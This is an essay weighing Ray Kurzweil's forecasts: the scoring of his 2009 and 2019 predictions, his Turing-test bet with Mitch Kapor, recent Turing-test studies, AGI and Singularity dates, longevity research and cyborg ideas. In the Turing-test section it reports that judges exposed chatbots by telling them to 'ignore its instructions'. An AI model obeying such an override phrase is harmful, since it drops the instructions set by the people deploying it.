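Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes everyday life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 in enough detail for others to check. Two of those dates have passed, so readers can weigh his forecasts for 2029 and 2045 against his record. People who have scored his predictions disagree widely about how accurate they were.

In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven predictions for 2009 that looked wrong. John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, writes in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* that Kurzweil replied that it was unfair to single out seven of his 108 predictions. Kurzweil counted 89 as entirely correct and another 13 as "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years. That October, in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) reviewed 147 predictions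 and counted 115 as entirely correct and 12 as essentially correct.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, got a much lower figure. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) split the forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and had nine volunteers assess them in random order, to avoid singling out the worst ones. The volunteers rated each statement on a five-point scale from true to false, and accepted anything that had come true by 2011. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, was harsher, but Armstrong and his co-authors trust that result less because the exercise was not blinded or randomised. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the test on the predictions for 2019, with 34 assessors making 3,078 judgements.

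| Who did the marking | Forecasts for | Statements | Right or mostly right | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | about 24% | about 65% |

The remaining statements were partly right or too unclear to judge. In the 2019 round, just over half of all judgements were an outright "false".

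### Why the scores differ so much

Some of the gap comes from how each marker divided the text into statements. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use by 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be conventional. One volunteer, commenting on Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), had marked the first half false and the second half true, which gives a score of 50%. Counted as one statement, the prediction is a miss, or nearly, since nobody needed foresight to expect ordinary roads in 2009. Splitting can also lower a score, because a forecaster loses four marks for one mistake if four statements depend on an invention that never arrives. Another reader counted a prediction as true only if every part of it held, and put Kurzweil's record at 10 to 20%.

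Vague wording leaves even more room for interpretation. Kurzweil defended his forecast of displays built into eyeglasses by pointing out that he had never said they would be common. He had said that people would commonly use translation software on the phone, and he cited apps released at the end of 2009 as evidence. He also insisted that many if not most chips were already three-dimensional, but Rennie cites a 2008 market survey that expected such chips to make up only about 25% of the memory market, and 6% of the rest, by 2015. Rennie complains that Kurzweil objects to literal readings of his words but defends himself with very literal ones.

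Kurzweil's defence has some force. When a *Newsweek* writer called some of his misses laughable, he answered, in a reply that the Foresight Institute reposted, that they were only a few years off. He had forecast a supercomputer capable of 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009, and IBM was building one for 2012, which it delivered on schedule. Being three years late on a ten-year forecast matters little if the question is whether computing grows exponentially, but it matters more to an inventor deciding when to launch a product, which is why Kurzweil started forecasting. Since Armstrong's volunteers already allowed two extra years, lateness can't explain most of the difference between 42% and 86%.

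Kurzweil also asked for reviews free of bias and of "myopic interpretations". This request is reasonable too, because an assessor who doesn't know what products are on the market will mark true predictions false, and an ambiguous forecast will look worse to a stranger than to its author.

The bigger problem is that nobody knows what a good score would be. A 42% success rate would be very poor for forecasts about ordinary roads, but excellent for forecasts as specific as the one that people would harvest idle computers on the internet to create virtual supercomputers with the capacity of a human brain. Armstrong and colleagues called 42% impressive because they thought many of the statements were that specific. But they formed this impression with hindsight, and there is no set of rival forecasts from 1999 to compare with Kurzweil's.

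Some of Kurzweil's most famous correct predictions also look less remarkable given what others already knew. In 1990 he predicted that portable computers would connect people to international networks of libraries and information services. Rennie points out that the French state had been giving away terminals for its Minitel network since 1981, and that by 1987 people were using almost three million of them to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers. Kurzweil wasn't the first to have the idea, though he was right that it would spread, when a *New York Times* reporter had called the American version of the vision illusory.

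Armstrong and colleagues concluded that people should trust the exponential trends in computing more than Kurzweil's judgement. Kurzweil puts his accuracy at 86% or more, while outsiders put it at 42%, so he probably isn't learning much from his mistakes.

### Hardware, software and what people want

Kurzweil's predictions about virtual reality did worst. In the 2019 round, five statements were called false by every assessor who marked them, and nearly all of these concerned virtual reality or simulated presence. Kurzweil expected phone calls to routinely include three-dimensional images projected into people's eyes, and a fully convincing artificial sense of touch to be widely available. He also expected carbon nanotube lattices to be a common form of computer circuit by 2019, but chipmakers were still using silicon that year.

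Kurzweil did better on privacy. The assessors gave one of their best marks to his forecast that people would protect themselves with nearly unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost every move they made. Their highest mark went to his forecast that a human underclass would still exist. He also did fairly well on software. He expected most computing power to go to large neural networks and similar methods, an unusual view in 1999 that was at least in the right direction. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* noted that speech recognition and live translation had become good only a few years before 2019, and that nobody could have predicted this just by extending the methods of 1999. His chess forecast was better still. Fortune reports that he said in the 1980s that a computer would beat the world champion in 1998, and one did in 1997.

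This pattern is slightly odd for someone whose theory rests on hardware. Kurzweil had to rely on his own judgement about what the machines would be made of and whether people would want to wear them, because the law of accelerating returns doesn't cover those details. His forecasts that most meetings and most teaching would take place remotely failed in 2019, though they arguably came true for a while in 2020 because of a pandemic. Most people could have met by video well before 2019, but they didn't want to. Max More's old objection, that people are slow to put new technology to use, explains failures like this better than any shortage of computing power.

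Some readers of the 2019 results suggested that Kurzweil is usually right but early. If he is a decade early, his predictions for 2019 should come true in 2029. If everything takes twice as long as he expects, they should come true in 2039. The same corrections would move his 1999 forecast of human-level AI from 2029 to 2039 or 2059. Such a correction now looks least necessary in AI, which is one reason his bet with Mitch Kapor is interesting.

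### The bet with Mitch Kapor

In 2002 Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, judges exchange text messages with people and with a machine, and the machine passes if the judges can't reliably tell it from the people. According to *Bet 1* (2002), the bet's public page, the $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet.

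Turing left most of the details open. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, fills them in:

- Kurzweil, Kapor and a third person they agree on form a committee, which picks three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges don't know.
- Each judge interviews the computer and each foil for two hours, so a single trial takes 24 hours of interviews.
- The computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
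- Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two foils.

The computer and the foils may both lie about their life stories. The foils must be people whose intelligence has not been enhanced by a machine, even one outside the body. A strict reading would exclude anyone who relies on a chatbot, so the committee will presumably have to be lenient.

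These rules are stricter than they look, because even a machine that imitates people perfectly could fail. If the judges could only guess, each would rank the four candidates at random, independently of the others, and call the lowest-ranked one the machine. The computer would have an even chance of finishing in the top half and, because ties count in its favour, a 9/16 chance (about 56%) of passing a trial. A session consists of at least three trials, but the general rules don't specify how many the computer has to pass. In three trials, it would succeed 92% of the time if one pass were enough, but 18% of the time if it had to pass all three. The outcome of the bet could therefore depend on the committee's detailed rules, even if the machine's ability is no longer in doubt.

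Kapor (2002), in *Why I Think I Will Win*, argued that people's bodies, senses and feelings shape everything they think and talk about, and that most of what they know is tacit and unwritten. A machine that learned by scanning a library would therefore lack most human knowledge, and a smart judge could expose it by asking about the experiences that matter most to people. He also pointed to AI's history of overconfidence, especially the 1980s boom and bust in "expert systems", programs that applied rules taken from human specialists.

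Kurzweil (2002), in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, agreed that expert systems were a dead end and that emotion is central to intelligence. But he thought researchers could work out how the brain produces emotion and copy its methods. He expected future machines to have real or virtual bodies, and to learn by interacting with people and watching them online. He argued that whether a machine is conscious doesn't matter, because the Turing test only concerns performance. He conceded that a machine would have to invent a human past, which is harder than remembering one, and so expected it would need to surpass human intelligence to pass.

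Language models learned mostly from text, the method Kapor had dismissed, and without the brain scans and bodies that Kurzweil expected. Written text seems to contain far more human experience than Kapor supposed.

### Five minutes, fifteen minutes, two hours

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Each judge chatted with a person and a machine at once for up to five minutes, then had to say which was the person. A score of 50% would mean judges couldn't tell the difference, so 73% means they found the machine more convincing than the actual people.

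GPT-4.5's score depended heavily on its instructions. The researchers told it to behave like an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. When the prompt only gave it some background and told it to convince the judge it was human, its score fell to 36%. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, scored 23%, partly because some judges thought it too rude to be an AI.

These tests differ greatly from the one set out in the bet. The median game lasted 4.2 minutes and contained eight messages. The judges were undergraduates and paid online participants who mostly made small talk, and only about 12% of games included questions on knowledge or reasoning. Kapor has a say in choosing the judges for the bet, and he will presumably want people who know how these systems fail.

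Kapor's smart judge might still need different tactics. Asking about human experiences was one of the least effective strategies in the study, while typing nonsense or telling the witness to ignore its instructions was among the most effective. The researchers caution that these tricks may seem effective only because skilled judges chose them.

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports a later, longer test of 396 games in which everyone had to talk for the full 15 minutes. Judges picked GPT-5 over the real person 59% of the time, and Meta's older Llama 3.1 56% of the time. Llama had scored 65% in the five-minute version with similar online volunteers, so the extra time may have helped the judges a bit, although a drop of that size could also be chance. Fifteen minutes split between two conversations is still much shorter than two hours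 with each candidate. Jones and Bergen suggest tests of an hour or more, expert judges, and payment for correct answers.

Other experiments show how much the results depend on the model and the setting. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) reports that judges identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten WhatsApp tests, each lasting about seven minutes. *Human or Machine?* (2026) found that human judges were right about 73% of the time in spoken conversation. The bet involves only text, so judges can't identify a machine by its voice.

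Bergen, quoted in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, thinks these tests increasingly measure "humanlikeness" rather than intelligence. AI models already contain more knowledge than any person has, and they can pass only if their answers don't show it. This makes the bet a worse guide to AGI than either man expected in 2002.

Kurzweil has been careful about claiming victory. When a chatbot called Eugene Goostman supposedly passed the Turing test in 2014, he tried it, found it lacking and posted the transcript. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he expected a long run of dubious claims before a real pass. Outside forecasters mostly expect him to win. On the prediction site Metaculus, Barnett's (2020) question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* stood at 85% in October 2025. That seems about right, and much of the remaining doubt is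 about the rules and the judges rather than the machines.

### Human-level AI by 2029

Kurzweil's date of 2029 for AGI was early for its time, though not unique. Vinge had already predicted superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030. Academics were much more sceptical. At a 2006 conference marking AI's fiftieth anniversary, the organisers asked the audience when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. About 41% answered that it would take more than fifty years, and another 41% answered never. A few years later, in a survey of AI researchers by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, the median respondent gave human-level AI an even chance by 2040. Armstrong and colleagues found that published dates varied widely, with no visible difference between experts and amateurs. There was therefore no reliable consensus to compare Kurzweil's date with, but it now looks better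 than most of the alternatives.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers by an unreleased model. Kahn reports that they addressed more than 370 outstanding problems, some of them famous. Many of the papers came with proofs that a computer can check. Four years earlier, Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) had challenged Elon Musk to bet on AGI by 2029, and the pool grew to $500,000. One of their tests, turning arbitrary proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can verify, no longer seems out of reach. Another was to work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, which requires a capable robot, and robots have improved more slowly than language models.

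Whether Kurzweil's 2029 date holds therefore depends on how AGI is defined. If AGI means doing most of the intellectual work that people can do, it looks quite likely by 2029 and could come sooner. If it means doing basically anything a human can, the standard Kurzweil himself has used, the date is much less certain. He has kept it regardless. In a podcast interview quoted in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, he says people won't be convinced in 2026 but might be in 2027 or 2028.

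If his 2029 date proves correct, it will be partly because his errors cancelled out. The price of computing fell more slowly than he predicted, and brain scanning contributed little, but AI companies made up for this by spending billions of dollars to train single models and by finding better algorithms. He was broadly right that enough computing power would eventually lead to the software, but the details of his argument don't deserve much credit for the date.

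The 2045 date has weaker support. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the argument. Kurzweil forecasts that $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s. If the world spends a trillion dollars a year on computing, each year's new machines will then add 10²⁶ calculations per second, about as much as he attributes to all human brains combined. He expects $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s, so a year's new machines would have a billion times the capacity of all those brains.

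Kurzweil dates the Singularity to when the ratio reaches a billion because he thinks that would be enough to transform human life. It isn't clear why a thousand wouldn't be enough, or why a billion would be if the software were poor. If the computing power that $1,000 buys keeps doubling every two and a half years, the rate Epoch AI measured, it won't reach 10²⁶ calculations per second until about 2110, even starting from the most generous count for a 2025 graphics card. The Singularity could still come by 2045, or well before, but it would have to result from AI that improves AI rather than from the hardware trend Kurzweil used to choose the date.

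### Has the singularity begun?

Several prominent people think the singularity has already started. Musk declared in January 2026 that "we have entered the singularity", and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed in July, as Kahn recounts. Neither offered a test that could show the claim to be false. Altman had explained his view better in a 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, where he wrote that the takeoff had started and that the singularity "happens bit by bit". He means a long acceleration, similar to More's surge, that people live through and get used to, with most of the change still ahead. Like Kurzweil, both men have talked about people eventually having to merge with computers, but neither claims that this has happened.

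Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that the singularity had begun this year. He meant that science is outpacing people, which is a fairly mild version of Vinge's idea. That may well be true already in mathematics, since mathematicians could need months or years to work through OpenAI's proofs, but such a backlog falls well short of Vinge's event horizon.

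Patrick and John Collison, the founders of Stripe, use the term "singularity" to describe a change in business. In an August letter to investors, they dated it to January 1 and admitted that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". Besides the jump in new companies, they found that the median business among their 2026 customers was earning 50% more than the 2025 group had at the same stage. Other data suggest a narrower explanation. An analysis of US census figures by the Nasdaq Economic Institute found 20% more one-person firms since 2025, while the number of new firms with several people stayed roughly flat. The institute thinks AI agents let people run a company without hiring anyone. That is an important economic change, but spreadsheets and online payments also made it easier to start a business without being called the singularity.

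Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, was more cautious, placing humanity "in the foothills of the singularity", close to it but not yet there.

These people are describing something closer to the run-up to Kurzweil's 2029 milestone, not his Singularity, which requires machine intelligence far beyond that of all humanity combined and people who have merged with it. Kurzweil has more reason than anyone to announce that the Singularity has arrived, but he still expects it in 2045.

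## The promise of much longer lives

Kurzweil will be 97 in 2045, the year he predicts for the Singularity, so he will have to outlive nearly all the men of his generation to see it. He expects that by about 2032 medicine will add at least one year to people's remaining life expectancy every calendar year, a threshold known as longevity escape velocity. People could still die in accidents, but their remaining life expectancy would no longer fall as they aged.

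Kurzweil's argument applies the law of accelerating returns to the body. He wrote in 2001 that exponential growth holds for technologies "ranging from electronic to biological". In his later books, he argues that this is because biology has become an information technology. Researchers used to find drugs largely by trial and error. Now that they can read genes, and increasingly rewrite them, he thinks they can treat the body's processes as software, so medicine should improve exponentially, as computers do. His favourite example is the Human Genome Project, which by his account had read 1% of the genome after seven years. Critics expected it to take centuries, but 1% is only seven doublings away from 100%, and the project finished roughly on time.

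In *Fantastic Voyage* (2004), Kurzweil and the physician Terry Grossman describe three "bridges" to a much longer life. The first is current medicine, along with diet, exercise and supplements, which only has to keep people alive until the second, biotechnology that reprograms the body's cells. The second has to keep them alive until the third, robots the size of blood cells that repair organs from inside. Kurzweil takes about 80 pills a day, according to an interview quoted by PC Gamer. In remarks on a page called *Ray Kurzweil*, he credits the drug Repatha with lowering his "bad" cholesterol to 10, and concludes that heart disease no longer concerns him. That is too optimistic, because in a trial of 27,564 patients published in 2017, Repatha cut heart attacks, strokes and similar events by only 15% over about two years and didn't reduce deaths.

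Kurzweil's date for escape velocity, when medicine adds more than a year of life expectancy every year, has slipped by about 21 years in a quarter of a century. In the 2001 essay, he expected it within ten years. His 2024 book, quoted in *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'* (Hopewell, 2026), promised it "by around 2030" to "the most diligent and informed people". MIT News reports that he now says "roughly 2032".

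One reason may be that cheaper information about biology hasn't made treatments cheaper. The cost of reading a human genome fell from about $95 million in 2001 to about $500 in 2022, faster than computing improved. But Jack Scannell and colleagues found in *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency* (2012) that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research had halved roughly every nine years since 1950. The decline has since levelled off, but nothing like Kurzweil's exponential improvement has followed.

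### De Grey's repair programme

Kurzweil took the idea of escape velocity from Aubrey de Grey, a British computer scientist who moved into the biology of ageing. Life-extension enthusiasts had discussed something similar since the 1970s, but de Grey (2004), in *Escape Velocity*, gave it a name and a definition in terms of death rates. He also had a programme for getting there. Most researchers wanted to slow the processes that damage the body, for example with drugs that imitate a low-calorie diet. De Grey proposed to let the damage happen and repair it from time to time, as the owner of a vintage car does. He sorted it into seven kinds:

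| Damage | Proposed repair |
|---|---|
| The body loses cells and doesn't replace them | Stem cells |
| Worn-out ("senescent") cells refuse to die | Drugs or genes that kill them |
| Mutations in the cell nucleus cause cancer | Deleting the genes that let tumours keep dividing, then topping up stem cells |
| Mutations build up in mitochondria, which supply cells with energy | Backup copies of their genes in the nucleus |
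| Waste builds up inside cells | Microbial enzymes that digest it |
| Waste builds up between cells | Vaccines or antibodies that help clear it |
| Chemical links stiffen tissues | Drugs that break the links |

The repairs don't have to be perfect at first. De Grey calculated that a 30% longer healthy life would give the first patients about 20 extra years, in which researchers could develop better treatments. He thought the public would be convinced if researchers tripled the remaining life of healthy mice that were already two-thirds of the way through a normal lifespan. He gave this a high probability within ten years if funders provided perhaps $100 million a year. No laboratory has managed it, but de Grey never had that much money, so his forecast wasn't fairly tested.

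In 2005, 28 biologists objected in the journal *EMBO Reports* that none of Aubrey de Grey's proposed treatments had ever extended the life of any organism. One of them, the removal of senescent cells, has since done so. Darren Baker and colleagues reported in 2016 that clearing these cells from middle-aged mice lengthened their median lifespan by about a quarter.

### What escape velocity requires

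An adult's risk of dying doubles about every eight years of age. Halving the death rate at every age would therefore give each adult the current risk of someone about eight years younger, so a 68-year-old would have the risk of a 60-year-old. This would be a larger medical achievement than a complete cure for cancer, but it would add only about eight years to a young adult's life expectancy, and less to an old person's.

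A risk that doubles every eight years rises by about 9% with each birthday. To cancel this out, death rates at every age must fall by about 8.3% every calendar year. De Grey puts the figure at about 10% because he assumes that risk rises slightly faster with age. The table uses a simple curve in which risk doubles every eight years and deaths are most common at 86. It leaves out accidents, which would considerably lower the largest number.

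| Age now | Expected years left at today's death rates | After one halving of all death rates | If death rates fall 8.3% a year from now on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 | 58 | about 1,480 |
| 65 | 19 | 25 | 71 |
| 85 | 7 | 11 | 13 |

At escape velocity a person's risk of death stays constant, so how much longer they live depends heavily on their age when it arrives. An 85-year-old would remain as frail as before and gain about six years. De Grey makes the same point when he says the first person to reach 1,000 is probably only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, therefore has a strong personal interest in an early date.

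The curve also shows that de Grey's first step is bigger than it sounds, because adding twenty years would require cutting adult death rates to less than a fifth of what they are. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggests in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI could help double the human lifespan to 150, and calls this "on trend" because life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century. But that rise came largely from saving children. Adding another 75 years would require halving adult death rates more than nine times, a reduction of about 660-fold.

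### How fast lives have lengthened

Between 1950 and 2023, worldwide life expectancy at birth rose from 51.2 to 76.3 years for women and from 47.9 to 71.5 for men, according to *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates for 204 countries*. That is about four months per calendar year, the same figure Kurzweil gave TIME for the life expectancy people now get back each year from research. By this measure, medicine is progressing at a third of the rate needed for escape velocity, at which life expectancy would rise by a full year every year.

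Life expectancy at birth is the wrong measure of progress towards escape velocity, because it rises sharply when more children survive, while escape velocity concerns people who are already ageing. According to official figures, a 65-year-old in the United States could expect another 13.9 years in 1950 and 19.6 in 2019. The gain was about one month per year, a twelfth of the full year per year that Kurzweil's thesis requires.

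*Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century* (2024), by S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues, covers the United States, Hong Kong and eight of the longest-lived countries. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* reports that the researchers also found a marked slowdown in gains since 1990. They defined "radical" life extension as a gain of about 0.3 years of life expectancy per year, less than a third of escape velocity, and concluded that no developed country had sustained even that pace. On average, 5.1% of girls and 1.8% of boys in recent birth cohorts will reach 100.

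They also estimated that raising men's life expectancy from 82 to 83 requires a 9.5% cut in death rates, close to what the eight-year rule predicts. Raising women's from 88 to 89 requires a 20.3% cut, much more than the rule predicts. A life expectancy of 110 would require cures for most major causes of death.

Such figures describe a whole population in a single year, and a temporary crisis can distort them. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) avoids this by following people born in the same year, in 23 rich countries. In the leading countries, life expectancy rose by 0.46 years with each successive birth year from 1900 to 1938. If that had continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. For people born between 1939 and 2000, six forecasting methods gave gains of only 0.22 to 0.29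 years per birth year, and none predicted an average lifespan of 100 for any birth year.

Forecasts can underestimate lifespans, so Andrade and colleagues tested five of the methods on people born between 1919 and 1938, whose lifespans they already knew. Some methods gave figures that were too low, one by 2.4 years on average, but none by enough to explain the whole slowdown. More than half of the slowdown comes from death rates before the age of five, which are observed rather than forecast and can't fall much further. In Switzerland, which they examined in detail, the historical gain of 0.52 years per birth year falls to 0.20 in the forecast. If death rates fall twice as fast as expected, the gain is still only 0.32 years.

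None of this proves that lives have reached a limit. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* recalls that many experts in the 1960s thought death rates had little further to fall, until better prevention and treatment of heart disease proved them wrong. De Grey objects that Olshansky's paper shows only what everyone already accepted, that much longer lives need breakthroughs against ageing, and then calls the breakthroughs "implausible" without giving a reason. He is right about this, because a trend from a period without any treatment for ageing can't show what such a treatment would do. Olshansky and his co-authors themselves write that the limits "are not brick walls".

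In 2000, the biologist Steven Austad bet Olshansky that the first person to live to 150 had already been born. Austad says the new paper changes nothing, since both men had always agreed that he would need a breakthrough to win, probably by mid-century. But for escape velocity to arrive by 2032, as Kurzweil predicts, treatments that greatly reduce deaths from old age should already be doing well in large human trials.

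### Testing treatments against ageing

Results in humans have been modest so far. In 2020 Unity Biotechnology, backed by Peter Thiel and Jeff Bezos, reported that its drug against senescent cells relieved arthritic knees no better than a placebo. In the PEARL trial, published in 2025, 114 healthy adults took a placebo or low doses of rapamycin, a transplant drug that lengthens the lives of mice. After 48 weeks the drug hadn't reduced the fat around their organs, the trial's main measure, though women on the higher dose gained some lean tissue.

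The most ambitious approach is partial cellular reprogramming. Shinya Yamanaka shared a Nobel Prize in 2012 for discovering that four genes can return an adult cell to an embryo-like state. A fully reprogrammed cell loses its specialized function and may become cancerous. Partial reprogramming switches on some of these genes for a limited time, in the hope that the cell will work like a young one and keep its function. In 2020 the laboratory of David Sinclair, a Harvard geneticist, used three of the genes to improve the sight of old mice and of mice with glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. In 2024 Carolina Macip and colleagues gave the same three genes to very old mice and roughly doubled their remaining lifespan, adding about ten weeks.

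Life Biosciences, a company Sinclair co-founded, treated its first patient this year. A virus carries the three genes into nerve cells in the eye, where they switch on only while the patient takes an antibiotic, doxycycline (Ledford, 2026, *World-first*). The company presented its first results in October at a meeting of eye doctors (Park, 2026, *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People*). Three people with glaucoma had each received the lowest dose. Life Biosciences' *Pipeline* reports no serious side effects after 56 days. In two of the three patients, at least 28% of the tested points in the field of vision had improved by more than four decibels, which means the patients could detect a light about 2.5 times dimmer at those points than before.

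That would be remarkable if it lasted, because existing treatments can only slow glaucoma. But the trial had no control group, and patients often do better on this test once they are used to it. DeepTech's *“返老还童”疗法首次用于人体！2名青光眼患者视野出现改善* (2026), a Chinese account of the results, points out that the company hasn't released the full visual-field maps or the eye-chart scores. The next patients will get three times the dose. The trial will enrol at most 18 people and follow them until 2032, the year in which Kurzweil expects escape velocity.

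Even complete success would show only that one kind of nerve cell can recover. Pete Williams, a neurobiologist quoted by Ledford, says it is still unclear whether such cells are truly younger. He worries that a disaster in such a famous trial would set back the whole field. The eye is also an unusually safe place to start. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, whose authors include a cancer biologist, doubts that anyone could reprogram a whole body without serious side effects, because its tissues differ so much and depend on one another. The company's chief scientist says it is working on "one age-related disease at a time".

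### What AI has contributed

AI has had no obvious part in this trial, whose recipe comes from the 2020 mouse experiments. Its main contribution to reprogramming is in the laboratory, where in 2025 OpenAI and Retro Biosciences, a company funded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, used a specialised language model to redesign two of the proteins that Yamanaka's genes produce. The new versions raised markers of reprogramming in cells more than fifty times as much as the natural ones. Mentat, a site that summarises research, notes that this laboratory measurement is not close to a treatment. The markers also show cells turning into stem cells, and pushing cells harder in that direction isn't obviously helpful when the aim is to stop partway.

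AI has got further with a drug for a single disease. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target for treating pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that mostly affects older people, and to design a molecule that acts on that target. In a 71-patient trial published in 2025, patients on the highest dose gained 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on the placebo lost 20. Finding the molecule took about 18 months, but testing it in people has taken years.

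Kurzweil's answer is that "digital trials" will replace human ones, and Hopewell quotes his claim that simulators will produce the evidence "in hours". On Science Friday he cited AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which he said got 200 million of them "exactly correct". The institute that hosts the predictions rated about 35% of them as highly accurate. That is still an extraordinary advance, but knowing a protein's shape isn't enough to predict what a drug will do to a person over twenty years. To predict that, a simulator would need long-term data on people who have taken treatments for ageing, and hardly any exist. AI could greatly speed up the search for such treatments, but researchers would still have to wait to find out whether the people who took them lived longer. 2032 therefore looks far too early, although a date later in the century doesn't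 seem absurd. De Grey gives even odds for the mid-to-late 2030s, and the geneticist George Church has suggested 2050.

### The investors

Several people who fund or run AI companies have also paid for longevity research. The first was Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal who also gave money to early AI groups. In 2006 he pledged $3.5 million to the Methuselah Foundation, which de Grey had co-founded, with $500,000 up front and the rest to match other people's donations. He said that de Grey's approach could let many people now alive enjoy radically longer and healthier lives. His gifts had passed $7 million by 2017, and he also supported the SENS Research Foundation, which took over de Grey's programme in 2009. The foundation's scientists moved two mitochondrial genes into the nucleus of human cells, and one of its spin-off companies has begun human trials of a drug to remove a toxic form of cholesterol.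 These results are reasonable for a few million dollars, but they are still far from rejuvenation.

Google founded Calico in 2013 to study ageing. Google's co-founder Larry Page said in an interview that curing cancer would add only about three years to average life expectancy, so he wondered whether people were working on the right things. Calculations from death rates support his estimate. Between 2014 and 2021, Calico and the drug company AbbVie committed up to $3.5 billion to their joint work. In 2018 Calico reported that the naked mole-rat's risk of death doesn't rise with age, so the doubling of risk seen in humans doesn't occur in all mammals. Calico's drugs have been less successful, and in 2025 a treatment for the nerve disease ALS failed to slow the illness.

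Altman put $180 million into Retro, as Antonio Regalado revealed in *MIT Technology Review* in 2023. Altman became interested because of experiments in which old mice seemed partly rejuvenated after sharing the blood of young ones. He said he had put all his available wealth into Retro and a fusion company. Retro wants to add ten healthy years to human life, which would mean cutting death rates by nearly 60%. In 2025 it was preparing its first human trial, of a pill to help brain cells clear waste in Alzheimer's disease.

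Funding for longevity research has grown as its aims have become more conventional. Thiel gave a few million dollars to a plan to defeat ageing altogether, while Calico and Retro spend far more on basic biology and particular diseases. The largest start-up, Altos Labs, works on reprogramming cells and has raised about $3 billion from backers including Bezos. Hopewell cites an estimate that investment in the whole field was $8.5 billion in 2024.

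### Cryonics as a fallback

If escape velocity comes too late for him, Kurzweil's fallback is "cryogenic freezing", usually called cryonics. After a customer's legal death, a cryonics company replaces much of the water in the body with chemicals that turn glassy in the cold, to prevent damage from ice. It then stores the body, or just the head, in liquid nitrogen at −196 °C. Alcor, an Arizona organisation that Max More once ran, charges more than $200,000 for a whole body.

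The best evidence in favour comes from small organs. In 2023 researchers at the University of Minnesota stored rat kidneys in this way for up to 100 days, then warmed them and transplanted them into five rats, which survived on them. But large organs are much harder to warm evenly, and nobody has revived a whole mammal from such temperatures. A future doctor would also have to repair the damage from the preservation itself and cure whatever killed the patient. Supporters answer that a small chance of revival is better than certain burial. That is a fair argument for someone who can spare the money, though it includes no estimate of the chance.

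Thiel has signed up too, but says he did so more as an ideological statement than because he expects it to work. Altman paid a $10,000 deposit in 2018 to Nectome, a start-up that planned to preserve the fine structure of the brain so that a computer might one day reconstruct the mind. The procedure would kill the customer, so the company intended it for terminally ill people.

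## The promise of merging with machines

The word "cyborg" comes from *Cyborgs and Space* (1960), in which the engineer Manfred Clynes and the psychiatrist Nathan Kline argued that adapting astronauts' bodies to space made more sense than surrounding them with a bubble of Earth's atmosphere. Devices joined to the body would regulate it automatically, leaving the astronaut free to think. Their working example was a rat with a small pump under its skin that slowly released drugs. They also imagined a fuel cell that would recycle carbon dioxide and make breathing unnecessary.

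Kurzweil wants machines to do much of the thinking too. He expects robots the size of blood cells, like the ones he hopes will repair organs, to travel through the brain's capillaries and exchange signals with its neurons. He writes in *celebrating* (2020), a set of older essays he reissued for the fifteenth anniversary of his 2005 book, that the robots could block the signals from a person's senses and substitute those of a virtual world. More importantly, they would connect the brain to computers in billions of places at once, instead of through "one thin pipe".

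Kurzweil most wants to extend the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that handles language, planning and much of perception. In *How to Create a Mind* (2012), he describes it as a hierarchy of about 300 million pattern recognisers, which detect anything from the strokes of a letter at the bottom to irony at the top. The skull limits how many a person can have, so he would add more on remote computers. In a 2014 talk quoted by Subsense (2026), a company he now advises, he called this "a synthetic neocortex in the cloud".

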